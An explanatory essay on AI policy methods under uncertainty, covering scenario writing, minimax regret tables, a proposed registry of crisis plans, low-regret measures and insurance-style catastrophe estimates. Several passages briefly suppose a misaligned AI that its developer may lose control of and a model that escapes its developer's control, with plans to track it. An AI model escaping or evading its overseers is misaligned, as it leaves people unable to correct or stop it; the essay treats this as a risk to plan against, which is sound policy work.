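The group found a gap in its own plan. It wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause development before either has a superhuman AI programmer. But a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that the other side is complying, and much of that technology did not yet exist. The group went back and added an earlier crash program to develop it. This also changed what the group thinks governments should do now.

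A payoff table could easily have hidden the problem. It would have listed the pause as one row with a number in each column, without showing that the pause is available only if the government starts another project years earlier.

Stories can also test the numbers in a table. In the licensing example, audits score 40 under misalignment. To defend that score, a writer would have to explain whether an auditor who finds signs of misalignment in a company's best model could stop the company when a rival is only two months behind, and whether the government would support her if the company objected. If the story convinced the government that audits would score below 30, the regret for audits under misalignment would exceed 40, and licensing would become the minimax regret choice.

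The AI Futures Project applies its test to several popular ideas. People who want to "beat China" to AGI often don't say what the United States should do with its lead before China catches up. Plans to retrain workers depend on other jobs being available, but an AI that can do all knowledge work may soon be able to do those jobs too. The group is also skeptical of liability laws. In its story, a company has an AI that may be misaligned and a Chinese rival two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of the AI or stop and lose its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it doesn't resolve this choice.

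The group accepts that liability could help in a future where the main danger is misuse. Its criticism therefore depends on the choice of story, just as the ranking in the licensing example depended on whether the table included power concentration. For modest proposals like liability, the group suggests writing a story in which the proposal matters, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to change the original story to reach it.

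Passing the test is a low bar, as the group acknowledges. The policy $a$ has to beat doing nothing, $a_0$, in just one plausible scenario. The loose sense of "no-regret" requires it to do at least as well as nothing in all of them:

$$\exists s:\ V(a,s) > V(a_0,s) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \forall s:\ V(a,s) \ge V(a_0,s)$$

In the licensing table, licensing and audits both pass the story test because they beat having no new rules under misalignment, but they fail the stricter test because they do worse than no new rules under power concentration.

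A detailed story is also unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of happening as written given that the earlier ones did, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. Yet people tend to find an event more likely after imagining it in detail, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project thinks anchoring on one scenario may be the biggest risk of its method, which is partly why it writes scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

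The equilibrium question can mislead too. One reader of the post objected that leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. Under the group's method, writers can have an actor go against its interests if they give an explicit reason. But a writer can give a reason for almost any behavior, so outside reviewers have to judge whether the reason is good.

### Filing plans before a crisis

A story by one author also can't show what other organizations intend to do. Leading AI labs already have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. Mengesha points out that these policies apply within individual companies and treat each kind of hazard separately. They lack explicit plans for a cyberattack that disrupts biosafety in research laboratories, or for a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself.

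Under Mengesha's proposal, an independent panel with rotating members would choose such scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They could do this without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps.

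A lab might plan to track an escaped model with monitoring tools that run on a cloud provider's servers, while the provider plans to suspend the lab's account as soon as it hears of the escape. Each plan might be sensible alone, but together they would leave nobody tracking the model. An analyst using an ordinary payoff table for a single government would miss this conflict unless they already knew both plans.

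Mengesha takes inspiration from RDM, but the panel could include only a limited number of scenarios in the registry because people would have to write a response to each one. Drills and real incidents would help the panel update the registry.

Labs may have little reason to file useful plans, since everyone would benefit from coordination while the burden would fall mainly on whoever had to slow down or hold resources in reserve. Vague plans also preserve a lab's bargaining power. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. An organization could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred.

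These incentives could distort the plans in two ways. A lab might set its triggers so high that they would almost never require action, and the authority would have to catch this when assessing the plan. Also, since the bond penalizes only a failure to act, a lab that withdrew a useful medical system after a false alarm would keep its money while patients lost the benefit. Mengesha recognizes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. A regret-based score would also count the lost treatments.

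Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when players don't know how much is enough, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this partly to uncertainty about how others will respond. A registry could reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't show where the threshold for an AI catastrophe lies, so the experiments only partly support creating one.

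### Is a "no-regret" step free of regret?

To calculate the regret of a single step $x$, we can compare the outcome with it to the best outcome available without it:

$$R(x,s)=\max\{0,\;V_{\text{without }x}(s)-V_{\text{with }x}(s)\}$$

The first payoff includes the best other use of the same money and staff. The second covers all the step's consequences, including any mistakes it leads later officials to make.

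One apparently safe step is to build AI competence in the public sector. A February 2026 RAND newsletter lists this among Mazarr's recommendations for making the country more competitive. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a specific version, in which Congress would give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for evaluating advanced AI.

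This step would have zero regret only if CAISI's experts were worth more than every other use of the money in every scenario, including one in which AI progress soon stalls. That is unlikely to be strictly true. But if the budget is the only loss, the regret is tiny by government standards, so "low-regret" is more accurate than "no-regret". Fist and colleagues ask that each of their measures cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the automation of AI research and its risks prove unlikely.

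A scenario in which the government abuses CAISI would be more serious. Fist and colleagues want the center to place staff inside AI companies, sign contracts with them and inform export controls. A future administration could use that access to protect favored companies or punish critics. The country might then have been better off without the expanded center, and the regret from expanding it could greatly exceed $84 million.

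Fist and colleagues anticipate this danger and exclude measures that would create a regulatory apparatus "likely to be misused". This is a reasonable safeguard, but it depends on how likely one thinks misuse is, so someone who distrusts the government more could reject a measure that Fist and colleagues accept.

The authors also recommend a consortium to develop the verification technology that the AI Futures Project found missing from its story. They say that barely 50 people worldwide work on it, by some optimistic measures. The payoffs in this table are invented and show how much better or worse off the country would be with the consortium.

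| Scenario | Effect of funding | Regret if funded | Regret if not funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI is dangerous and both countries want a deal | +50 | 0 | 50 |
| AI is dangerous and one country refuses any deal | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The countries sign a deal and one cheats undetected | −30 | 30 | 0 |

Without the last scenario, funding has a largest regret of 1, so it can fairly be called low-regret. The last scenario raises that figure to 30, because the technology is good enough to persuade a government to sign an agreement but too weak to detect cheating. Funding is still the minimax regret choice, since refusing it has a largest regret of 50, but this would change if undetected cheating caused a loss of more than 50. A government could reduce the danger by requiring independent tests of the technology before signing.

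### How a future gets left out

Scenario writers have to discard most possible futures to keep their lists readable. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has explained in unusual detail how it did this for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team identified 25 factors that could affect important decisions, reduced them to nine that were as independent as possible, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival.

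Nine such questions produce $2^9 = 512$ combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. The four exclusions it explains would leave 210 combinations, so most of the reduction from 210 to about ten came from grouping similar futures. Outside experts reviewed the work and could point out plausible futures the team had missed.

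The team left out any future in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. This exclusion matters a great deal for regret. The team left out such a future "not because it is unlikely", but because it considered futures with misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number.

Suppose restricting these models would lose 20 points of benefit if nobody misused them on a large scale, and prevent 60 points of harm if somebody did. With both futures on the list, the largest regret is 20 for restricting the models and 60 for allowing them. If the list leaves out the future without large-scale misuse, restricting them becomes a no-regret policy in the strict sense.

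The exclusion made sense for the team's purpose, which was to help governments anticipate problems. But a list that warns well of dangers can be a poor basis for calculating regret, because it tends to omit futures in which a precaution was unnecessary. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, includes benefits in the comparison by using scenarios to explore how different costs of AI risk could affect net benefits for the country and the world.

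The team also ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, because they thought AI would probably not become a security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This exclusion seems questionable too, since governments could start racing because they expect those gains, even if those gains never arrive. In that future, an expensive national project might have a large regret that the list would not show.

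### Estimating the cost of imagined catastrophes

Some futures are missing because nobody has thought of them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to look for them, based on American terrorism insurance. A 2024 exercise required insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive cesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta. The scenario gave the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but these details were enough for insurers to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation.

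For AI, one group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and damage of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. Everyone would repeat the process regularly. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three categories: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round should move some catastrophes from the third category to the second. The process is meant to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

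They begin with a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss up to time $t$ is

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes up to time $t$ and $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th one. If an average of $\lambda$ catastrophes happen each year and the average loss from each is $m$, the expected loss is $\lambda m$ per year.

Suppose underwriters think that one imagined catastrophe would happen once in 200 years and cost $200 billion, and that another would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $2 trillion. The expected losses are $1 billion and $2 billion a year, or $3 billion in total. An analyst who used only the historical record would estimate zero, because neither catastrophe has happened. But if there is also a catastrophe that nobody has imagined, which happens once in 1,000 years and costs $10 trillion, the true expected loss is $13 billion a year.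 The underwriters' estimate is closer to this than the analyst's, but it still omits more than three quarters of the expected loss.

The process therefore reduces dependence on any one author's judgment more than dependence on imagination. Writers who have spent months on a story may overrate its likelihood, so Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently. They also want the stories to include detailed causes and possible countermeasures. Detail can reduce pessimism, because a story with many necessary steps is less likely than a vague fear suggests. But underwriters can assess only the scenarios that somebody has written, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process cannot eliminate deep ambiguity.

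Comparing lists from separate teams could give some idea of how many scenarios are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If two teams each wrote 20 distinct scenarios and 10 appeared on both lists, the same method would suggest a total of $20 \times 20/10 = 40$, of which the teams had found 30. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to imagine. If both teams had read the same books, their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Recruiting people from different fields would probably help more than asking the same team for another 20 scenarios.

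The underwriters' estimates rely on probabilities, which robust methods try to avoid. No insurer has a claims history for an AI catastrophe, so parties who reject each other's forecasts may reject the underwriters' too. They could instead use the scenarios as columns in a payoff table, add futures in which AI brings large benefits and no disaster, and choose a policy by minimax regret. They would still have to agree on which scenarios are too unlikely to include.
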